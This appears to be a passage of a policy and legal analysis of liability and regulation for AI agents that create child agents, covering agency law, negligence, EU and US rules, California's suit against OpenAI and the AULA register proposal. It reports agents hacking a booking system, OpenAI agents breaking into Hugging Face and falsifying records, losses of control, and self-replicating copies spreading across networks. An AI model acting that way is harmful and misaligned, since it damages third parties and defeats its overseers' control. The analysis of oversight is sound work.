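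Suppose a traveller hires a human travel agent, Ana, who appoints Ben to book the hotel. If Ben books the wrong week, the traveller can hold Ana responsible. Ben also owes duties directly to the traveller, because under section 3.15 he is the agent of both Ana and the traveller.

If Ben wrongs the hotel, however, the hotel can't hold Ana responsible merely because she appointed him. Under Section 2351 of the California Civil Code, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent is not responsible to third parties for the subagent's acts.

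These rules don't literally apply if Ana and Ben are programs. Agency requires both sides to consent, and section 3.15 of the Restatement requires the subagent to be a person. The official comments describe computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Most importantly, the trip agent can't compensate the traveller for a mistake the way Ana can for Ben's.

Applying the rules literally could create the liability gap that the sufficiency argument rules out. Under another section of California's code, if Ana appoints Ben without authority, Ben is only Ana's agent and the traveller has no connection with him. If a court applied that rule to programs, an unauthorised child would be legally tied only to its parent, and neither program could pay damages.

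It may be hard to decide whether a child agent is authorised. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m. and sends it by FedEx for $150, although the post office would charge $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to use FedEx, because a reasonable person with the same instructions could have believed the employer would agree. By that standard, a traveller who uses a product that creates child agents by default has probably authorised a short-lived one to search for hotels. Authority to create a persistent copy on a rented server is much harder to infer from "book me a trip".

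Courts can avoid this problem by treating a child as a further use of the same tool. On that view, the traveller who used the parent also used the child, even if nobody expected the child to exist. The third premise then holds for an ordinary agent tree, though on the basis that the child is a tool rather than a subagent.

Subagency works better between companies. If the trip agent hires a travel company's agent, and that company passes the hotel booking to another firm, the travel company can take Ana's place because it can consent and has assets. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that Workday itself, rather than its software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent.

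A traveller may still be bound by what an agent does after its authority ends. Under the Restatement, a principal who revokes an agent's authority must give the agent notice, and apparent authority can last until an outsider should no longer believe the agent is authorised. If a persistent copy of the agent keeps booking after the traveller closes the session, an airline that still sees a valid card may have a good claim to the money.

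### Harm without a careless person

The second premise is much weaker when an agent harms a stranger. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. But the employee must have broken a legal duty, and a program has no legal duties. The owner of a hammer isn't liable for every injury it causes. Someone injured by software usually has to show that a person or company was careless, or that the product was defective.

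Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Wanting a place doesn't make the user responsible for a hack he neither requested nor expected. The person who lost the place would have a better claim against the user if he had ignored a warning, or against the developer if it knew that its agents did such things.

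Negligence, the legal term for this kind of carelessness, requires a duty to take care, a failure to do so and a loss that results. American judges sometimes express the required care as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a check for duplicate bookings costs 50p per trip and prevents a 1% chance of losing £280. The expected loss is £2.80, so the company should make the check. Negligence claims for purely financial losses often fail, however, so the traveller would do better to rely on a contract with the company.

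The harm must also be foreseeable, and two British decisions show how much this test depends on how a court describes the harm. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), oil from a ship in Sydney Harbour caught fire and damaged a wharf. The ship's operators could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water, so they were not liable for the fire. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him. The claim succeeded because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

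Blycha and colleagues argue from *Hughes* and similar cases that a deployer can be liable for a foreseeable kind of harm even if the exact way it happened was unforeseeable. Since published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions, an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk that its deployer should foresee. This argument is convincing for break-ins, since after July 2026 a developer testing hacking agents can hardly claim that an escape was unforeseeable. It is less convincing for new kinds of harm, such as harm from an unexpected interaction between two companies' agents that had each behaved safely alone.

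### Defective products

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused certain kinds of damage, even without proof of carelessness. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must consider how people could foreseeably use the product, as well as its ability to learn or gain new features after release. A child agent's behaviour may therefore be relevant to the developer's liability even if the child was created after the product went on sale.

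The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage when a claim is plausible but technical complexity makes this excessively hard to prove. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them.

The directive only lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and the loss of data they don't use professionally. If the hotel child agent deleted the traveller's family photographs, the traveller might have a claim. The cost of a second plane ticket would not be covered because it is a purely financial loss, and an attack on a company's servers would not be covered either. The new rules apply only to products that businesses put on the market after 9 December.

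The directive also excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a persistent copy ran on such a model, its victims might have no manufacturer to sue. A company that built the same model into a commercial product could still be liable for that product.

American courts have no equivalent statute for software, but they can apply existing product liability theories. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible and whether the developer considered the risks of autonomous operation. For an agent that creates other agents, a shared budget or a limit on spawning depth would be an obvious safer alternative, since some products already have them. The firm also expects claims that vendors failed to warn customers about security risks.

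### California v. OpenAI

American states have begun to examine whether the Hugging Face attack broke existing laws. On 3 August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that the company may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and to stop the hacking tests until it could run them responsibly. Later that month, Alabama opened an investigation and issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

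In September, a public-interest nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court over the attack, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. California itself sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 placeholder defendants. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean water or a safe road.

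The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The state still has to prove these allegations.

| The state's allegation | Other evidence |
| :- | :- |
| Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack | METR's investigation found about 700 |
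| OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs | OpenAI has described signs in May and June |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this to the Attorney General's Office |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Not established |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

Attorney General Rob Bonta has called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but that count does not show how serious the others were. A "loss of control" could range from an unwanted edit on a wiki to a break-in at another company.

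OpenAI responded in a statement that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to a CNBC report quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI also pointed to the reports it had published, the organisations it had notified and the safeguards it had strengthened. The fact that other labs share the problem is a weak defence if OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but it may affect what counts as reasonable care. The strengthened safeguards could also help OpenAI argue that there is no continuing danger for a court to end.

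California wants a court order against the alleged practices, repayment of money people lost because of them, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If the court counted only 80 incidents, each would owe $200,000 in penalties, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But courts can also count violations by, for example, the number of people a company misled, so the claim about misleading statements could cost OpenAI far more than the attack. An order restricting its tests might matter more than either penalty.

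The case will probably reveal little about parent and child agents, because OpenAI's own testing system started most of the agents. The state is challenging how OpenAI ran and described its tests, so the case also does not address which agent did what. On autonomy, Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

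Ryan Calo, quoted in the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), thinks a criminal prosecution is unlikely to succeed because the company or individual would have to be at least reckless. A civil claim would be easier to win because carelessness short of recklessness can be enough.

### Agents that nobody can trace

A right to compensation is of little use if the victim doesn't know whom to sue. According to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events during the intrusion but could not tell which model was behind it. OpenAI identified the model through its own investigation. Another company, or a person running an open-weight model at home, might never have come forward.

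The fifteen attorneys general attributed all 17,000 actions to a single "agent". That mistake makes little difference to OpenAI's liability, because the company ran all the agents involved. It would matter much more if ten customers' agents flooded one hotel's website, since each customer might be responsible for only part of the damage.

Evidence can also disappear before anyone knows it is needed. OpenAI erased the agents' first message board in early July while rebuilding a crashed service. Claude Code normally keeps a child agent's transcript for 30 days, but people often have years to sue. The European directive's disclosure rules help only once the injured person has found a defendant, and only if the records still exist. Keeping records longer would help, but it would also mean storing more of users' private information.

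Several companies may have contributed to the harm. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape an agent's behaviour, which doesn't fit agency law's usual pairing of one principal with one agent. Having several defendants does not in itself create a gap in liability, since the same thing happens when a bad driver and a faulty brake together cause a car crash. But each defendant can blame the others, and the claimant has to pay to litigate that dispute.

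The sufficiency argument holds to different degrees for the main kinds of agents:

| Whose act caused the harm | Who is most likely to answer for it | Main difficulty |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A subagent's | The user for purchases; the deployer or developer for carelessness or a defect | Showing what went wrong inside the tree |
| Another company's agent's | That company, and perhaps the company that hired it | Getting records from both |
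| A persistent copy's | Whoever started it or carelessly let it continue | Finding that person |
| Separately started agents acting together | Each deployer, for its own part | Dividing responsibility with no common parent |

Spawning agents therefore creates few gaps in liability when one traceable company runs the whole tree of agents. The third premise fails in practice when a copy is still running after every record of its parent is gone. It does not apply to agents that find each other, because they have no parent.

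Kolt (2026) objects more broadly to relying on agency law, because incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not control AI agents that act very quickly, in large numbers and for reasons that people can't interpret. However, a damages award only has to change the behaviour of the company that decides how many agents to run and what limits to give them, even though it can't deter a program. The award can do this only if the company expects someone to trace the harm back to it.

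### Strict liability and insurance

Strict liability would make a defendant pay for harm even if it had been careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would put advanced AI in a category that courts already use for activities such as blasting with explosives. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes treating whatever an AI does as the act of whoever deployed it. Under that rule, the law would treat OpenAI as if the company itself had hacked Hugging Face.

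Existing law on dangerous activities is a poor fit for most web agents. It generally covers uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous despite reasonable care. Testing a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off might qualify, but having an agent book a hotel wouldn't. Traditionally, the rule applies to physical harm, so even a serious data breach might fall outside it. A legislature would probably have to write a new rule.

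The best reason for strict liability is specific to agents that create other agents. Suppose each extra agent has a 0.1% chance of causing £5,000 of harm despite every reasonable precaution. The expected harm is £5 per agent. Under negligence, a careful deployer pays none of it, whether it starts ten agents or a thousand. Under strict liability, a thousand agents would cost the deployer £5,000 on average, so it would have a reason to start another agent only if the work was worth more than £5. Courts would struggle to judge whether a task needed 40 agents or five. Strict liability leaves that decision to the deployer and makes it pay for any harm that results.

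It would also answer much of the objection about unforeseeable harm, because victims would not have to prove that anyone should have expected the accident. They would still have to show that the defendant's agent caused it, so the rule would do little for victims of untraceable agents.

Much depends on who counts as the deployer. The company that supplies the agent is a better choice than the traveller who uses it, because the company can set spawning limits for every customer and spread the cost of claims through its prices. If the traveller were the deployer, booking a holiday could expose them to a ruinous claim over a child agent they never knew existed. The company would still need some protection from liability when users remove those limits or deliberately tell an agent to do harm.

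Strict liability can't make an insolvent company pay. A small developer could earn fees from thousands of agents, then close when they cause a loss larger than its assets. Compulsory insurance would provide some money for victims, as it does for road accidents, and insurers might charge less for agents with shared budgets, short leases and good logs. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage people from using agents at all if there are no practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

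Insurance is easiest to provide when accidents are independent, but agents running on the same model may fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 users, each with a 1% chance of a £500 claim in a year. The average yearly cost is £50,000 whether or not the accidents are independent. If they are, the total will usually fall between about £40,000 and £60,000. If one fault affects everyone, the insurer pays nothing in most years and £5 million in about one year in a hundred. An insurer can prepare for this by holding large reserves or buying its own insurance, but that makes cover more expensive.

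The hardest case is a persistent copy of an agent with no known owner and no insurance policy. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses money from the insurance industry to compensate people hit by drivers who are uninsured or can't be found. A similar fund, paid for by AI companies, could compensate a hotel for damage by a stray agent before anyone proves who started it. Careful companies would pay for some of the harm that careless ones caused, and investigators would still need to find and stop the agent.

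## Whether AI regulation covers agents that create agents

A compensation fund pays after something has gone wrong. Regulation should work earlier, by setting out what companies must build, watch for and report. Lawmakers wrote most of the current rules before agents that create other agents were common, so it is worth checking whether each rule covers agents at all, whether it treats an agent tree as one system or many, whether it requires a way to stop the whole tree, and whether it requires anyone to report incidents.

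| Instrument | Reaches agents? | One system or many? | Way to stop the tree? | Incident reports? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| EU AI Act | Yes, as AI systems and through their models | Unsettled | Only for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Yes, if serious |
| California's SB 53 | Only through the developer's model | Not addressed | No | Yes, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Only through the developer's model | Not addressed | No | Yes, within 72 hours |
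| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Yes, by name | Advises testing agents singly and together | Advises a way to take agents offline | No legal duty |
| US commitments of September 2026 | Through the companies that signed | Left open | Left open | No legal duty |

### The EU's definition of a system

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and does not define agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an agent meets every part of this definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also treats the existing definitions as sufficient, but describes the Commission's views on agents as "only preliminary". *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents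 raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky feared the definition might miss agents' autonomous actions. That seems unlikely for the trip agent, since buying a ticket influences something outside the program.

Counting as an AI system brings few duties, however, because most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those intended for recruitment or credit assessment. Booking a holiday is not listed as high-risk, so the trip agent's provider would mainly have to make clear that people are dealing with AI. The traveller would have no duties, because the Act exempts private use.

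A general assistant that can also book holidays might face stricter rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines from May that treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these stricter rules for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

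### One system or many

The Act does not specify where one system ends and the next begins. If the trip agent and its three children run in one company's harness, it makes sense to treat them as one system with one provider. An airline's booking agent would be a separate system, because the airline controls it. Nannini and colleagues point out that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system are regulated separately, and their providers have different duties.

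Spawning complicates this when a child differs from what the provider assessed. Under the Act, a change to a high-risk system can require a new assessment if the provider did not plan for the change and it affects compliance. A provider that documented in advance what roles and tools child agents may have, and how many levels deep spawning may go, could argue that each new child is part of the original system. That argument would be much weaker if the agent used the command line to start a child on an unfamiliar model. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

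*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the Act provides no clear way to attribute the behaviour that emerges from such composite systems. Its argument relies partly on the claim that autonomy is a structural difference, not a matter of degree, which is hard to reconcile with the continuous range of designs that Rombaut found. The argument about attribution is stronger for a persistent copy, because the Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their authority, and a runaway copy may be under nobody's.

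### What Europe can stop

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. If the whole tree of agents is one system, a button that stops only the parent should not satisfy this. If each child is a separate system, a provider could install 156 working buttons and still be unable to stop the tree quickly. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because agents are meant to work largely without people.

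The duties on general-purpose models matter more for now. The AI Office, which enforces these duties for the European Commission, gained its powers on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and providers that follow it must always assess four risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks. The code also lists self-replication among the capabilities to consider, and calls for testing models with the tools and scaffolding that turn them into agents. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the code also covers collusion and failures of coordination between AI systems.

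The Commission can also act against a model directly. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Withdrawing a hosted model would stop every tree of agents that depends on it, along with millions of harmless chats, so it is a poor way to stop one badly behaved tree. Withdrawal would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

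### American laws and Singapore's advice

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade oversight. The law does not mention agent trees or require a stop mechanism. A small company that uses somebody else's model to build an agent that spawns others has almost no duties under the law.

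Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, with the main difference here being a 72-hour reporting deadline.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is the only instrument in the table that regulators wrote specifically for agents. It advises companies to limit each agent's tools and permissions, connect its identity to someone accountable, and plan how to take malfunctioning agents offline. These measures are close to what an agent tree needs, but the framework is voluntary.

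The US commitments, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, are also voluntary. Companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The White House has since given six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require each company to show an auditor that it can stop a whole tree of agents, which would be a more useful test than checking whether it has a shutdown policy.

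The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. If those traits include self-replication, the bill's reach would depend on how it defines the term. A ban on any model that can copy itself to a poorly defended server would, judging by Palisade's tests, cover open-weight models that people already have, while a ban on any agent that starts another would cover the trip agent. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that does not include an agent starting a child agent to book a hotel.

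### Who had to hear about the German wiki

The wiki incident is a good test of reporting duties because the unauthorised activity was extensive, the damage was modest and OpenAI did not volunteer the information. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

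Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Nolan gives deadlines of 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, but these come from the code of practice, not the article. If the 15 days began when visitors connected to OpenAI reached the wiki on 21 June, they ended on 6 July, before the AI Office could enforce the duty.

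On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI told regulators before the outside researchers published their findings on 4 September. "We take the matter very seriously," Regnier said that day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

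*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. Thousands of unwanted posts on a nearly abandoned wiki hardly fit that definition. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report a separate security incident known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI filed no formal report on it. The headline presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but the article concedes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

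The Act's exemption for research is another obstacle. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the exemption covers the summer's incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI had the wiki agents work on the live web. But the Act describes such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, so training exercises may not count.

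If the lawyers are right, the law requires the least reporting about internal models, even though these often run with the fewest safeguards. The owner of a damaged website suffers the same harm whether or not the model that caused it was for sale.

The Commission is testing the limits of its powers anyway. In early October, it convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office also sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, who did not name the companies, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigation raises the question of whether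 the Act covers models that escape from testing.

American law required even less. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these events. He is largely right about SB 53, under which a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That might describe the Hugging Face attack, in which agents falsified records and broke into a research cluster, but probably not the case of agents that swapped answers on a wiki.

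After the Hugging Face attack, Casar and Representative Pat Ryan wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. His first question cannot be settled yet because the date of the European report is not public. The second does not depend on the first, because a company that can choose what to disclose has an obvious reason to leave out embarrassing incidents.

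None of these duties would have alerted the wiki's moderator, because the reports go to governments. A better rule would require companies to tell the owner of a system promptly when they learn that their agents have entered or altered it without permission, however small the damage. Companies would also send regulators urgent reports of serious cases and a periodic list of minor ones, because regulators could otherwise miss a report about a stolen password among thousands about single unwanted edits.

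### Standards for identity and management

Technical standards could fill in details that legislators leave out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on agent standards in early 2026, including a project on how organisations should identify agents and authorise what they do. For agent trees, a useful standard would specify how to record which agent created a child, whom the child acts for and when its authority ends. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, but governments and large companies often require suppliers to follow them.

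ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how companies manage their AI systems. A company that follows it assigns responsibility for those systems, assesses their risks and corrects problems, and an outside auditor can certify that it does so. The certificate covers the company's procedures, not the behaviour of a particular agent. A certified company could still sell an agent that creates other agents which keep running after it stops, unless the company's own risk assessment had identified this as a problem.

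European standards bodies are writing more specific standards for the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues expect the cybersecurity standard to address where a system should enforce limits on an agent's privileges. They favour enforcing them outside the model, as with the narrowing tokens described earlier. But much of the research on attacks against agents appeared too late for the current drafts. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report in which the Future Society, a policy organisation, expects that the standards will not cover agents adequately.

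### Registers of agents

A register would record which person or company is accountable for an agent. The EU already has a database for high-risk systems, but Blycha and colleagues note that it probably leaves out most agents and does nothing to control their behaviour once they are running.

Several researchers want broader registers. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration. The simplest gives an agent a unique identifier. The next records its function, deployer and permissions, and gives the deployer some legal protection in return. The highest adds a bond, which is money set aside to pay for harm. In October 2026, three leading British AI researchers made a related request to the UK government for common standards that let an agent "prove whom it acts for and show the limits of its authority".

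There is already some commercial demand for a reliable register. Blycha and colleagues report that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorised. Such a register might let those banks admit some agents instead of excluding all of them.

### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues' proposal, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), is the most detailed about agents that create agents. It would link every registered agent to an identified person or company and to a machine-readable statement of what the agent may do. Software called a legal interlock would check each significant action before the agent takes it, and could allow the action, deny it, refer it to a responsible person or forward it to a central system for a decision.

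AULA calls any agent created by another agent a "replicant", whether it is a copy of its creator or a subagent with a different job. An agent and its replicants form a "collection", much like an agent tree. Using one word for both subagents and copies makes sense when deciding who is responsible, since the answer should not depend on whether a child resembles its parent. It is less helpful for control, because a subagent that ends with its task is easier to stop than a copy built to outlast its parent. AULA partly addresses this by giving each replicant's credential an expiry date.

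The responsible person would set the shape of the collection in advance. For the trip, the instructions might allow three replicants, no further generations, £600 in total and an expiry on Friday. Spawning would then work like this:

1. The trip agent asks to create a child for the hotel.
2. Its interlock checks the request against the limits on number, depth, spending and permitted models.
3. If the request passes, the child receives its own entry in the register beneath its parent's, and a credential that cannot exceed its parent's authority.
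4. When the child tries to book a room, its own interlock checks the booking, and the hotel's interlock separately checks the child's credential.
5. When the child finishes, the system retires it.

The limit of three would also prevent the duplicate flight booking, because the trip agent could not start a replacement child. A simpler harness could prevent the same mistake with a counter, so AULA's main addition is that the airline can check the limits too.

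The collection also sets its own limits. AULA caps how many decisions agents may refer to a person, so that a growing tree of agents does not overwhelm its supervisor with requests. If the agents exceed the cap, the interlock narrows what they may do or stops them from spawning more until the person catches up. An agent may not approve requests from replicants it created.

The responsible person would shut down a collection by revoking the first agent's authority, which invalidates every credential derived from it. Participating businesses would then refuse every agent in the collection without having to find each child. Revocation ends an agent's legal authority, but the agent can keep running, so AULA records both when the authority ended and when the program stopped. Revocation also reduces the risk from apparent authority, because an airline could hardly claim to have relied on a credential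 that its own software had rejected.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The chain of credentials exists only if the software that starts a child agent takes part, so a child launched another way has no credential. The system can refuse to deal with that child but cannot prevent it from existing. Someone could tamper with an interlock or suppress its records. Strangers who are harmed must still rely on ordinary liability law. The claim that AULA prevents certain failures "by construction" still needs a formal specification, and there are no reported results yet from simulations comparing AULA with existing controls.

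Most of the researchers also work for Nooriam, a company that has applied for patents on the architecture. They would make the protocols open but not every component, so a government that required AULA would need to know how much licences would cost. The commercial interest is a good reason to wait for independent tests, though it doesn't make the design wrong.

The Hugging Face attack shows how such a register could help. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in. If it had required a registered credential as well as a login, stolen logins alone would not have let the agents in, and Hugging Face could have traced a valid credential to OpenAI. But the agents also ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and an attacker who exploits a security flaw can bypass a credential check.

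### New rules or old ones

The case for applying existing rules is strong when one company runs the whole tree of agents. Current definitions cover its agents, its safety duties can apply to the whole tree, and liability law gives it a reason to be careful. A regulator could achieve a lot just by explaining that a single stop control must stop every child agent. New legislation takes years and may write today's product designs into law. A rule about "subagents", for example, would be tied to an outdated design if companies changed how agents divide their work.

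Gardhouse and colleagues nevertheless argue that policymakers need to change their approach soon, because rules built around a single model or system will miss risks that arise when agents are in use, especially when several companies each control one part. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish between agents under one organisation, agents under rules that several organisations share, and agents on the open internet. Clearer guidance could solve much of the problem within one organisation. On the open internet, no existing body can issue and revoke every agent's identity, so somebody would have to create such a body.

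Australia's 2025 national plan relies on existing law and reserves new legislation for gaps, but the government has since announced mandatory AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027.

New rules could be hard on small developers. Suppose a start-up's customers create 10,000 agent trees a day, each with a parent and three children. Under a rule like AULA's, the company would have to file 40,000 registrations a day, many for agents that last three minutes. Registering the product once and keeping a private log of its child agents would be far cheaper, and a court could still trace a child agent to the company. Individual registration makes more sense for persistent copies, which are fewer and more likely to outlive other records.

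Registers also raise privacy problems. AULA's public record would leave out names, but the registrar would know who is behind each agent and could disclose their identity where the law allows. The central system would receive a record of every significant action, with its time and a digital fingerprint of its contents. Even without the contents, these records could reveal when somebody travels, shops or contacts a doctor. A log kept by the company until a court or regulator needs it would expose less, although the company might lose or alter it.

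The agents that most need to be registered are the least likely to register. Blycha and colleagues answer that participating banks, shops and hosting companies would refuse unregistered agents, leaving them fewer places to get money and computing power. This works only if businesses can recognise agents. An agent posing as a person using Chrome would not need a credential, and requiring one from every human customer to catch such agents would be a heavy burden.

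A copy that runs on hijacked devices may not need to deal with businesses. In one of Anthropic's simplified tests, which Blycha and colleagues cite, an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. In the same study, each generation of copies left notes for the next, and the copies' success rate at getting a model running on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. A register would not stop this kind of spread, but secure devices and internet providers that quarantine infected ones might.
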